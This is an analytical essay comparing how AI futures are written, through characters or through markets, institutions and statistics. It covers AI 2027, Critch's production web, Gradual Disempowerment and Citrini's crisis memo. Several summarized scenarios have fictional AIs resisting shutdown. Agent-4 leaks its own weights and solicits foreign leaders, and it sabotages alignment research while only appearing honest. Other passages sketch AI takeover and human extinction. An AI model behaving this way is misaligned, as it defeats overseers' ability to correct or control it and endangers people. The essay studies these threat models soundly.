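# AI futures told through markets, institutions and statistics

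## What a scenario without a main character looks like

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and what would then happen to people. Governments, think tanks, investors and AI researchers write them. Some authors offer a scenario as a forecast, their best guess at what will happen. Others write several at once to use in planning, an approach supported by *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (x-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). The paper argues that neither knowledge of AI nor forecasting technique yields reliable predictions, so a strategist does better to test a plan against several plausible futures. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from GO-Science, the British government's science office, contains five such futures for policy makers to test their policies against.

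Scenarios also differ in what they focus on. In an agent-centred scenario, events depend on the decisions of identifiable people, governments, AI systems or labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI). It usually has a climax, a single event or decision that determines the outcome. A system-level scenario describes changes in markets, institutions or statistics, and no single person, lab or event determines how they unfold. For example, firms automate, wages fall and the source of tax revenue shifts from workers to machines, until the world has changed beyond recognition.

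System-level scenarios include most accounts of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. They also include the AI researcher Andrew Critch's stories of companies that automate themselves and the investment-research firm Citrini's memo about an economic crisis caused by AI. Readers may learn less from these scenarios than from a story with a villain, where they know whom to blame and when to start worrying.

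### A lab, a vote and two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has become the standard agent-centred scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and the sequence of AI models it trains. Each model speeds up the research that leads to the next. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster, Agent-2 triples its speed, and by September 2027 about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of progress every week.

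China steals Agent-2, which keeps a Chinese rival close behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its makers tried to train into it, and that it is sabotaging research on misalignment. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to continue with Agent-4 or slow down, with the Chinese rival two months behind.

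The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and in mid-2030 an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, though in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects power in the good case to end up with a double-digit number of tech oligarchs and government officials.

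Kokotajlo and colleagues described a future nobody can know in such detail because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Writing a full scenario made them notice questions they would otherwise have skipped, and specific predictions let anyone check years later who was right. Co-author Eli Lifland gave another reason in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland said that people will read a story to the end, and that the danger feels more real to them in a story than in an abstract argument.

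Lifland also acknowledged that the more detail a story contains, the less likely it is to come true as written. For instance, the team had to give its AIs specific goals, and chose ones that Lifland remembers rating at perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Picking the most likely event at every step can also produce an unlikely story. If each month carries a 3% chance of something wild, to use Lifland's figure, the most likely month is always a quiet one. A writer following this method would therefore describe five quiet years, although the chance of five quiet years in a row is only about 16%. A scenario made of smooth trend lines has the same problem.

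The title of *AI 2027* is a similar compromise. According to a later note in it, 2027 was the team's most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

*AI 2027* still contains a good deal of system-level material. A panel of key metrics for 2026 puts worldwide capital spending on AI at $1 trillion, AI's peak power draw at 38 gigawatts, and its share of American power capacity at 2.5%. In a footnote to October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by one percentage point over the year. By 2029 the two countries' arms buildup seems to have "a momentum of its own". These passages could appear in a scenario with no characters, but the ending depends on a vote, which makes the scenario as a whole agent-centred.

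### Many actors do not make a system

Who or what a scenario's sentences are about is a separate choice from how power is spread in the imagined world, so including many powerful parties doesn't by itself make a scenario system-level. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse because its schemes describe the spread of power. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) similarly distinguishes futures with one all-controlling AI from futures where many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time, and adds that most discussion until recently assumed the former. The five futures in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, differ in the speed of AI progress and in how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is.

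AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel of sorts, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. Its cast is therefore larger, with three American companies, a Chinese one, the White House, and several dozen other governments. One company's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. Agent-4, expecting its makers to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. After the President orders the shutdown, Agent-4 leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the internet and writes to foreign leaders to offer its services. In the end, three AIs negotiate a division of outer space, with half going to the Chinese model and a quarter to each of the others.

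Power is spread widely in this scenario, but somebody's decision still drives every turn of the plot. The closest thing to a system-level cause is the intense pressure to release products in late spring 2027, and even then the story shows executives arguing in board rooms until one side wins. The commentary after the story covers system-level effects, listing three main consequences of a close race: stronger pressure not to slow down, earlier release of powerful models, and a wider variety of AIs. The author deliberately gave the racing pressure little weight in the plot because OpenBrain, in the original scenario, already used only 3% of its computing power for alignment, the work of giving AI the intended goals.

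Conversely, a writer could tell the rise of one monopolist entirely in market shares, without mentioning any meetings. Small choices of wording are enough to shift attention from people to conditions. In CFG's scenario "The Plateau", a "data wall" limits progress, without anyone having created it or decided to stop there. In the GO-Science report, "uncertainties" interact to create the future in which policy makers will operate.

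### Four devices

Readers follow a story's characters from one moment to the next, and the characters' wishes explain what happens. A writer who leaves characters out needs substitutes, and four are common. The sample sentences here are invented.

Eras and phases divide time by the condition the world is in, where an agent-centred story would divide it by events: *In the Delegation Era, firms left routine decisions to AI systems and kept the final signature for themselves.* A dashboard is a set of indicators, statistics followed over time, that together describe the state of a world: *At the start of 2031 unemployment stood at 9.4%, AI systems wrote 97% of new software, and the average bank took four seconds to decide on a loan.* Writers who want to show a transfer of power without a coup often use a shifting share of activity, the fraction of output, income, work or decisions that belongs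 to one group: *Human workers earned 58% of national income in 2027 and 31% in 2036.* And an institution can take the place of a person: *The state, which no longer needed its citizens' taxes, lost interest in their schools.*

That last sentence is the only one of the four that includes a motive. It is also the most doubtful, since a state has no interest to lose in the way a minister does. The reader can't tell from it whether one person cut a budget or many people each cut a little.

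All of these devices also appear outside system-level writing. *AI 2027* has a panel of metrics, for example, though it isn't a story about statistics. The devices matter more when a scenario relies on them alone.

### One event, told twice

Here is an invented event with a lab as its subject:

> In March 2029 Halden, an AI lab, cut the price of its claims-handling agent by 90% to win the insurance business before a rival could. Its chief executive approved the cut despite having seen a forecast that insurers would dismiss 40,000 claims handlers within a year. By the next spring they had dismissed 38,000.

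And with a market:

> In early 2029 the price of automated claims handling fell by 90%. Insurers that kept human handlers lost customers to cheaper competitors. Within a year the trade employed 38,000 fewer people, and by the next spring there was little demand for human claims work.

The lab version supplies a motive, and a person who knew what would happen and could have refused. It is weak on the insurers, who only react. The rival in the opening sentence suggests that a refusal would have delayed the job losses by some months at most, but this version makes it easy to think that a more scrupulous chief executive would have saved 38,000 jobs.

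The market version adds the missing explanation of why one insurer's good intentions would not have helped, which is that customers would have left. But the price just "fell", so nobody could learn from those three sentences that a company set it, or why. The "appetite" at the end is an agent metaphor, wording that describes a number or a thing as acting by its own will. It sounds like an explanation but adds no information.

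Most of this can be fixed. One more clause in the market version could identify who cut the price, and the market could remain the subject of everything else. So when a system-level scenario is unclear, the form may be the cause, or the author may just have left something out.

### Five tests of clarity

Five questions make it possible to compare scenarios of either kind:

1. Does the text name a cause?
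2. Does it trace the mechanism, the chain of steps by which the cause produces its effect, including what people or firms do at each step?
3. Does it show who could have changed the outcome?
4. Does it say how likely the harm is, and how bad?
5. Does it say when the harm becomes irreversible?

A scenario can pass all five tests and still be wrong about everything, because they measure clarity rather than truth. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which argues for writing concrete scenarios, concedes that being concrete may make authors more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they glossed over.

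*AI 2027*, the standard agent-centred scenario, explains causes well. Its training process rewards Agent-4 for looking honest, because real honesty can be distinguished from its appearance only on a narrow range of checkable tasks, and rivalry with China then discourages the people in charge from stopping. Its account of mechanisms is mixed, despite the detail. It describes how Agent-2 is stolen: about 25 servers each leak some 4% of the model, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. But little in the story depends on that procedure. Lifland told AXRP that the catastrophe is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, which makes the biological weapon one of many ways the story could end. The AI Futures Project essay admits that scenarios in general do not show which of their details matter to the outcome.

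AI 2027 has two endings that branch from a committee vote, and comparing them seems to show who could have changed the outcome. The comparison works as a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have differed without the supposed cause. Here, if two votes change, humanity survives. The vote may matter a great deal, but it doesn't settle the outcome as neatly as the two endings imply, and the team trusts the comparison less than the layout suggests. By Lifland's account, people get lucky more than once in the slowdown ending. The team also tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but didn't find one that seemed realistic. In comments on the AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, Kokotajlo called it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending, when it would probably have found some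 way to resist.

The scenario is plain about the size of the harm, since almost everyone dies. Likelihood is harder to convey in a narrative, because a story has to pick one path. The AI Futures Project essay points out how awkward it would be to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalizes the technology. So the probabilities go into footnotes and supplements, which many readers will not read.

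Kokotajlo and colleagues date the point of no return to December 2027, "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The killing comes two and a half years later. In between, the economy booms, most diseases become curable, and most people conclude that the alignment problem is solved. Without that date, a reader would put the disaster in 2030. A falling share or a lengthening era doesn't show when a change became irreversible unless the author supplies the date, and neither version of the insurance story does. Insurers could presumably rehire their claims handlers in 2030, but perhaps not in 2060, when hardly anyone under fifty would have done the job.

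## Scenarios told in phases, with institutions as actors

Without a vote like the one in *AI 2027*, a writer has to mark a scenario's turning points with phases. Some phase boundaries mark a change that explains what happens. For example, a historian might start a new chapter when a town's only factory closes, because a strike there no longer threatens anyone. Other boundaries only label a stretch of years in which things looked much the same.

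### Eras as growth rates

Dividing economic history into eras is a much older habit than writing AI scenarios. Scholars had long described slow growth among hunter-gatherers, faster growth among farmers, and faster growth still with science and industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned the sequence into a forecast. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a few exponential curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything the world economy produces, going back to two million B.C. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, so a single number, the doubling time, describes a whole era. In a revision from May 2000, Hanson's preferred model has these growth modes:

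| What grows | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 B.C. |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 |

Brain size isn't a kind of economy, of course. Hanson included it as the relevant sort of growth before there were people.

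The surprisingly late date in the last row, 2020, follows from the formula the model uses to join one era to the next, C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old mode and the new one. The exponent a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. If a is very large, the total is close to the larger output, and the switch is sudden. As a approaches zero, the changeover takes longer. Hanson's estimate for farming is 2.4, a fairly sharp takeover, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it is 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time, and the new part of the economy wouldn't outweigh the old until 2020.

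Hanson also tried simple addition, which changed the dates of the eras. That model needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, which dominates from 1730 until an industrial mode takes over in 1903. Hanson couldn't say what the extra mode was and labelled it with two question marks. The two models fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. So the current era began in 1730, 1903 or 2020, depending on the formula. A growth modeller commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained more generally that the data are very poor, and that any curve, including the Manhattan skyline, will fit if an analyst only has to declare it and call the rest error.

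Hanson suggests that an era may end when the economy reaches the size, density or level of technology that a faster way of growing needs to start. The boundary between eras would then mark a real threshold, but the paper doesn't identify the threshold for industry. It suggests only weakly that specialists sharing scientific knowledge made industrial growth possible, since the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750.

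The forecast assumes that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. Each mode in the table grows over a hundred times faster than the one before. Dividing the industrial doubling time by each of the three past speed-ups gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought in May 2000 that the world "will likely see" a change of this kind within a century. In a later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the wording is "could see". In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts the new doubling time at a month or less and concedes that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are pretty poor.

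When Hanson refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900, it gave almost the same industrial doubling time but put the takeover at about 2060. The model's estimates of speed are therefore steadier than its estimates of dates. The paper describes modes, transitions and the economy, but no harm to people, such as the loss of a job or a vote, and so it has no point of no return. It gives a cause only in outline, an unidentified threshold of scale.

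### Harm that the figures hide

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the best-known essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow catastrophe but gives almost no dates. Christiano wrote that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause the catastrophe. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotype that opens the essay, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

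A police force, for example, can count reported crimes, and developers can train a system by trial and error to reduce that count. The system could do this by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals they can't measure, and machine learning widens the gap. As companies and public agencies rely on it more, they push their chosen measures past the point where improving them makes people's lives better.

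In Christiano's one-line summary, a technique is the subject and "our ability" is the object. The "we" covers nearly everyone, and the story needs no liar or plotter. It has two loose phases, divided by whether a remedy works. At first people notice bad measures and fix them, but later the systems become too complicated for that. The harm is hard to see because it lies in the gap between a figure and what the figure is supposed to measure, and a dashboard would show steady improvement.

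Governments and companies have chased bad targets for centuries, and people have often caught the worst cases. But in a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't roll back the changes in this scenario. They would have no alternative to the collective system they had made, which would be much more powerful than they were, and the system could stop them. Christiano said that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, a term meant to include AI systems, wouldn't want a reversal.

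The first reason requires only dependence, like a city's dependence on its power grid. The second requires the stronger assumption that AI systems resist correction, which brings the story closer to the stereotype Christiano rejects at the start. He names a cause and explains why the damage would become permanent, but gives the timing only as "over time, eventually".

### From management software to extinction

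Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web", in which ordinary business decisions lead to human extinction. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the others automate further, and some even replace the chief executive.

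Highly automated firms negotiate faster than the rest and increasingly trade with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a production web, a group of companies that can operate without outside input. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

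By then human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members worry about whether the companies still serve humanity or merely appease it. An antitrust lawsuit would fail because it would have to show that consumers are worse off, and goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, are "well-defended" and supply people's basic needs. After that the companies have no reason to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humans die out.

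Companies and software take most of the actions. Humans appear as managers, regulators and worried board members, and near the end as a "we" that becomes certain all at once. Critch marks time with phrases such as "someday", "within a few years" and "eventually", and gives no date for the important boundary, the point at which the web can supply itself. Until then, outsiders can stop it by refusing to sell it steel or electricity, but afterwards a boycott has no effect.

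Other steps are less fully explained. The story calls the facilities "well-defended" but leaves out the decision to let private companies defend them. It is also vague about what the companies go on producing, and for whom, once they have stopped caring about human customers. Critch answers that their real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters that early training tuned for productivity. That is possible, but the story relies heavily on this answer and gives it only one sentence.

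Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In the second version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the production web, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Both versions end the same way as the first. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. The everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the group keeps going and that person catches up.

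*AI 2027* reaches a different ending when two votes change, whereas Critch keeps the same ending even after changing half the actors. Critch's method suits a claim about systems, but one author wrote all three versions, so the repeated ending illustrates the claim without testing it.

Critch attributes the outcome to competitive pressure to produce, though other researchers dispute this. The third version is the clearest about irreversibility. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, and the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Even this version explains why it is too late but not when it became too late. A story about industries can evidently have a timetable, since Critch later supplied one. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover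 to AI at 50%. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

### Three systems that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with why companies and governments serve people in the first place, which gets little attention in the production web. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them to do the work, and the paper suggests this second influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

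In the economy, companies depend on people spending their wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for work has made up around 60% for over a century. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies have to make those things to earn that money. If AI does the work, wages disappear, and people lose most of their say over what companies make.

Competition would push firms to replace human workers with AI. AI is also quick to copy, while a human expert takes years to train, and employers of humans face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. Even before any job disappears, if students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning or teaching it, which helps AI take it over.

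Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that compete to spread. Until now they could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited the damage, though not reliably. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on cultural material themselves.

The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but the worry is that AI systems could preserve an ideology hostile to humans in the same way, even after people had abandoned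 it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that depended on educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police can refuse. AI could produce the tax revenue, staff much of the security forces, and draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them. Elections might continue, with politicians following AI advice.

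The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by oil or similar income. They can be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. But these states still employ human police and civil servants, so they are evidence only of what happens when a government needs its people somewhat less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not be able to keep each other in check, because using one to fix another shifts the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and shared the money out, for instance, citizens would depend more on the state just when the state depended less on them. If it protected people from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they read. Companies can also influence the systems meant to restrain them. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and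 public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could do the same, then use the friendlier laws to earn more. And since all three systems face similar incentives to replace people, there may be no sound one left to rescue the others.

The phases in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues are degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever while controlling less and less of what happens. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal in the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

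In the paper's account of the economy, a bad outcome becomes a worse one as AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. For culture and the state, the paper's two terms mostly label the bad and worse outcomes without explaining how one leads to the other. The paper also includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising wages would be weak evidence of safety.

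Because the paper makes institutions the subjects of so many sentences, it sometimes describes them as agents with motives. An AI-powered state, for example, might pursue its own interests, "viewing humans as potential threats or inconveniences". Elsewhere the paper describes something more concrete that a reader could look for in a ministry, where officials remove human decisions from a process because those decisions cause errors and delays.

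The paper explains the cause of people's loss of influence much better than its timing. It shows clearly how AI weakens institutions' dependence on people, which had made those institutions serve them. Kulveit and colleagues say the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they list the thresholds for this among the questions for future research.

### A slow decline with an event in it

Scenarios can also combine a long decline with a sudden event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In the accumulative kind, AI creates severe vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political structures. The problems gradually converge and society becomes less resilient, until a triggering event leads to irreversible collapse.

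In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the outcome may not depend on the trigger, even though it comes where a story's climax would. If the society is weak enough, another trigger could cause the collapse even if the first were prevented. The hypothesis names several causes, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Under the hypothesis, the harm becomes irreversible at the collapse. But if almost any shock would have been enough, the last real chance to prevent the collapse came earlier, while the damage was still accumulating, and no event marks that chance.

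*A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, by a blogger who writes as L Rudolf L, begins by following companies. OpenAI releases a model in late 2026, for example, and in late 2027 Anthropic's leaders try to persuade the American president that they have built human-level AI. By the mid-2030s the story no longer follows companies, only governments, wealthy families and robots. The robots shipped in 2033 do the work of about 80 million people, and in 2040 the world's robots do the work of 4.5 trillion.

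Institutions in this scenario act through specific laws and deals, so a reader can follow how the state comes to protect incumbents. In 2033, the United States bars robotics companies from selling most services directly to consumers. A resident of Prescott, Arizona can instead borrow money, buy ten plumbing robots and obtain a local licence. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the accounts, but the resident officially counts as a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient. Competition would soon wipe out the profits, so licence holders work to keep newcomers out, and the few families that own anything valuable come to dominate local life.

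In the worst cases, particular people are to blame for the harm. North Korea's rulers, for example, no longer need workers or soldiers and let much of the population starve. In richer countries, most people live comfortably but lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. The AI systems do what their owners ask throughout, because the technology to control their goals was developed in time. People lose out because the owners compete with one another. Those who don't compete lose their importance, and over many rounds whatever spreads fastest comes to dominate.

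The chapters cover 2025 to 2027, 2027 to 2030, 2030 to 2040, and the years after 2040. A more informative boundary falls within the third chapter, in the mid-2030s, when cheap military robots and AI surveillance remove the threat of rebellion in much of the world, so rulers there no longer have to fear their people. By the 2040s, people probably couldn't dismantle the AI bureaucracies even if they tried, though the scenario never presents the mid-2030s change as the point of no return.

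Some readers thought progress in the scenario slowed down oddly around 2030. The author replied that AI research keeps accelerating, but the bottlenecks by then are energy, land and rules rather than intelligence. For example, AI systems can design promising drugs quickly and cheaply, but the medical revolution only arrives years later, in the late 2030s, because regulators still require clinical trials.

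### Institutions that slow things down

Other writing about AI focuses on delays of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

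Their phases run from a technology's invention to products and then to widespread use. The last step is slow, and in fields where mistakes can kill, they find that use lags decades behind the technology's development. One of their cases is a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

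The case helps explain why a product can exist for some time before it is widely used. A hospital can't learn from a developer's test how a tool will behave on its own wards, so it has to run its own tests, which takes time. Better AI doesn't automatically shorten that time, because a more complicated model can be harder to check. The actors in this story are hospitals, companies and regulators, and unlike the actors in Critch's, they have a practical reason to hesitate.

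In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now stress that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects on society. The essay sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Surprisingly, in the essay's view, some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share this assumption, and so concentrate on slowing AI down. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

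Medicine shows how the positions differ. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A defender of existing arrangements answers that trials, which take years, have always caused more delay than finding drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and which rules protect patients and which only cause delay. In their account, institutions provide stability but need serious reform to keep doing so. The essay also warns against preserving institutions for their own sake, and gives resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of the harm this can do.

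Some of the expected slowness also comes from AI's weakness at open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on these tasks and on ones with checkable answers. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That limit could disappear within a few generations of models, but better models won't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

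Both texts attribute delay to the time organisations need to test, learn and reorganise. In these accounts, harm comes mainly from using AI badly or preparing poorly for it, so *The missing quadrant* recommends a range of defences and calls resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected of them. Neither account depends on a point of no return, which is consistent because institutions that keep working can correct their mistakes. However, the accounts give readers no way to tell when institutions have stopped working.

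The reassuring texts and the alarming ones disagree about whether caution is a competitive disadvantage. In Critch's third version, countries that regulate strictly fall behind and give in. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that don't. The sepsis tool suggests the opposite, since a hospital that trusted it without checking would have treated its patients worse. Whether caution loses out probably depends on how soon mistakes become visible and who bears the harm. A hospital learns about missed sepsis within days. A bank that hands its lending to AI may seem to do well for ten years before the bad loans come due, and by then its more careful competitors may have closed.

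Treating institutions as actors causes trouble here too. "Institutions need reform" leaves out who would reform them. A more specific scenario could describe a drug regulator that begins to accept simulations in place of some trials on patients. A delay of several years would then end on a known date, and readers could find out who had approved the change and on what evidence.

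## Scenarios told through indicators

A statistic can show when a change happened, just as a regulator's decision can. If unemployment is 5% in one chapter and 10% in the next, readers know that things have got worse, even if they never meet the people responsible. Two long scenarios from 2026 depend on such figures. Citrini's memo gives dated figures in sequence, as a financial newspaper would. The British government's science office gives each of its futures six scores, all for 2030.

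### A crisis in the form of a memo

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* came out in February 2026 but is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Alap Shah, a co-author from outside the firm, supplied the idea. The memo opens with that morning's American unemployment rate, 10.2%, which is 0.3 percentage points higher than traders expected. Share prices have fallen 38% since October 2026. The rest of the memo explains how the economy reached this point.

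The chain begins in late 2025, when coding tools improve so much that a competent developer can copy the main functions of many business programs within weeks. Companies that rent such programs can use this to negotiate lower prices. One purchasing manager gets a 30% discount by telling the seller that OpenAI might build a replacement. Software companies lose income, so they lay off staff and spend the savings on AI.

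Their customers are doing the same, which hurts the software companies again. ServiceNow, a real company that sells office software, charges for each employee who uses it. When its customers lay off 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licences.

Citrini argues that a recession would give companies more reason to buy AI, even though recessions normally slow investment, because replacing employees with AI lowers total costs. In its scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

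The layoffs then reduce consumer spending. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of it, and many of them work in offices. Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts optional spending by 3–4%. Companies that sell to these people lose revenue and turn to AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs, in a loop that Citrini says has "no natural brake".

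AI shopping assistants do further damage by cutting the revenue of businesses that profited from customers' impatience. They compare every price, renegotiate forgotten subscriptions and pay in digital currencies to avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments.

Finally the trouble spreads to finance. Investment funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Those loans start to default in 2027. Some of the money behind them came from life insurers, and so from household savings. Regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital against such loans, just when nobody wants to buy the loans or invest in the insurers. Markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 Citrini is worried about $13 trillion of mortgages, because the borrowers could repay them only as long as they kept their salaries.

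| Date in the memo | Invented figure | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Growth in ServiceNow's new contracts slows from 23% to 14% | Clients need fewer licences and bargain harder |
| October 2026 | Job openings fall below 5.5 million | Companies stop hiring office workers |
| April 2027 | Growth in purchases on Mastercard's cards slows from 5.9% to 3.4% | AI assistants find lower prices, and people buy less |
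| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000 | The layoffs show up in official data |
| September 2027 | Lenders value a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, a software company, at 58 cents on the dollar | Software companies can't meet the terms of their debts |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and San Francisco house prices are down 11% in a year | Even the safest mortgages look doubtful |

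Citrini uses nine invented headlines and data releases in place of scenes. It presents ServiceNow's layoffs in a Bloomberg headline that reports slower growth, a 15% cut in staff and an 18% fall in the share price, where a novelist would show the meeting at which managers decided on the cuts. For investors, the headline may be almost as vivid as a scene, since quarterly results are an event in their working lives.

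Some of the headlines also contain more explanation than most real statistics do. In one, the credit-rating agency Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt and blames "AI-driven competitive disruption". In the Zendesk headline, the cause is the automation of customer service. But the releases on job openings and unemployment claims, like real ones, don't include a cause, so Citrini has to supply it in the surrounding text. There, for instance, two data companies confirm that most of the new claims come from white-collar professionals.

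### A product manager, a turning point and a crash

Citrini also uses older storytelling devices. A friend of the writers loses her $180,000-a-year job as a senior product manager at Salesforce. After six months of searching, she starts driving for Uber and earns $45,000. Citrini immediately adds that her story matters less than the arithmetic, and asks readers to multiply her case by a few hundred thousand workers.

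She matters more to the memo than that remark suggests. She drives for Uber, so she counts as employed and isn't included in the 10.2% unemployment rate. A reader who watched only that rate would miss her pay cut and the pressure that people like her put on other drivers' wages.

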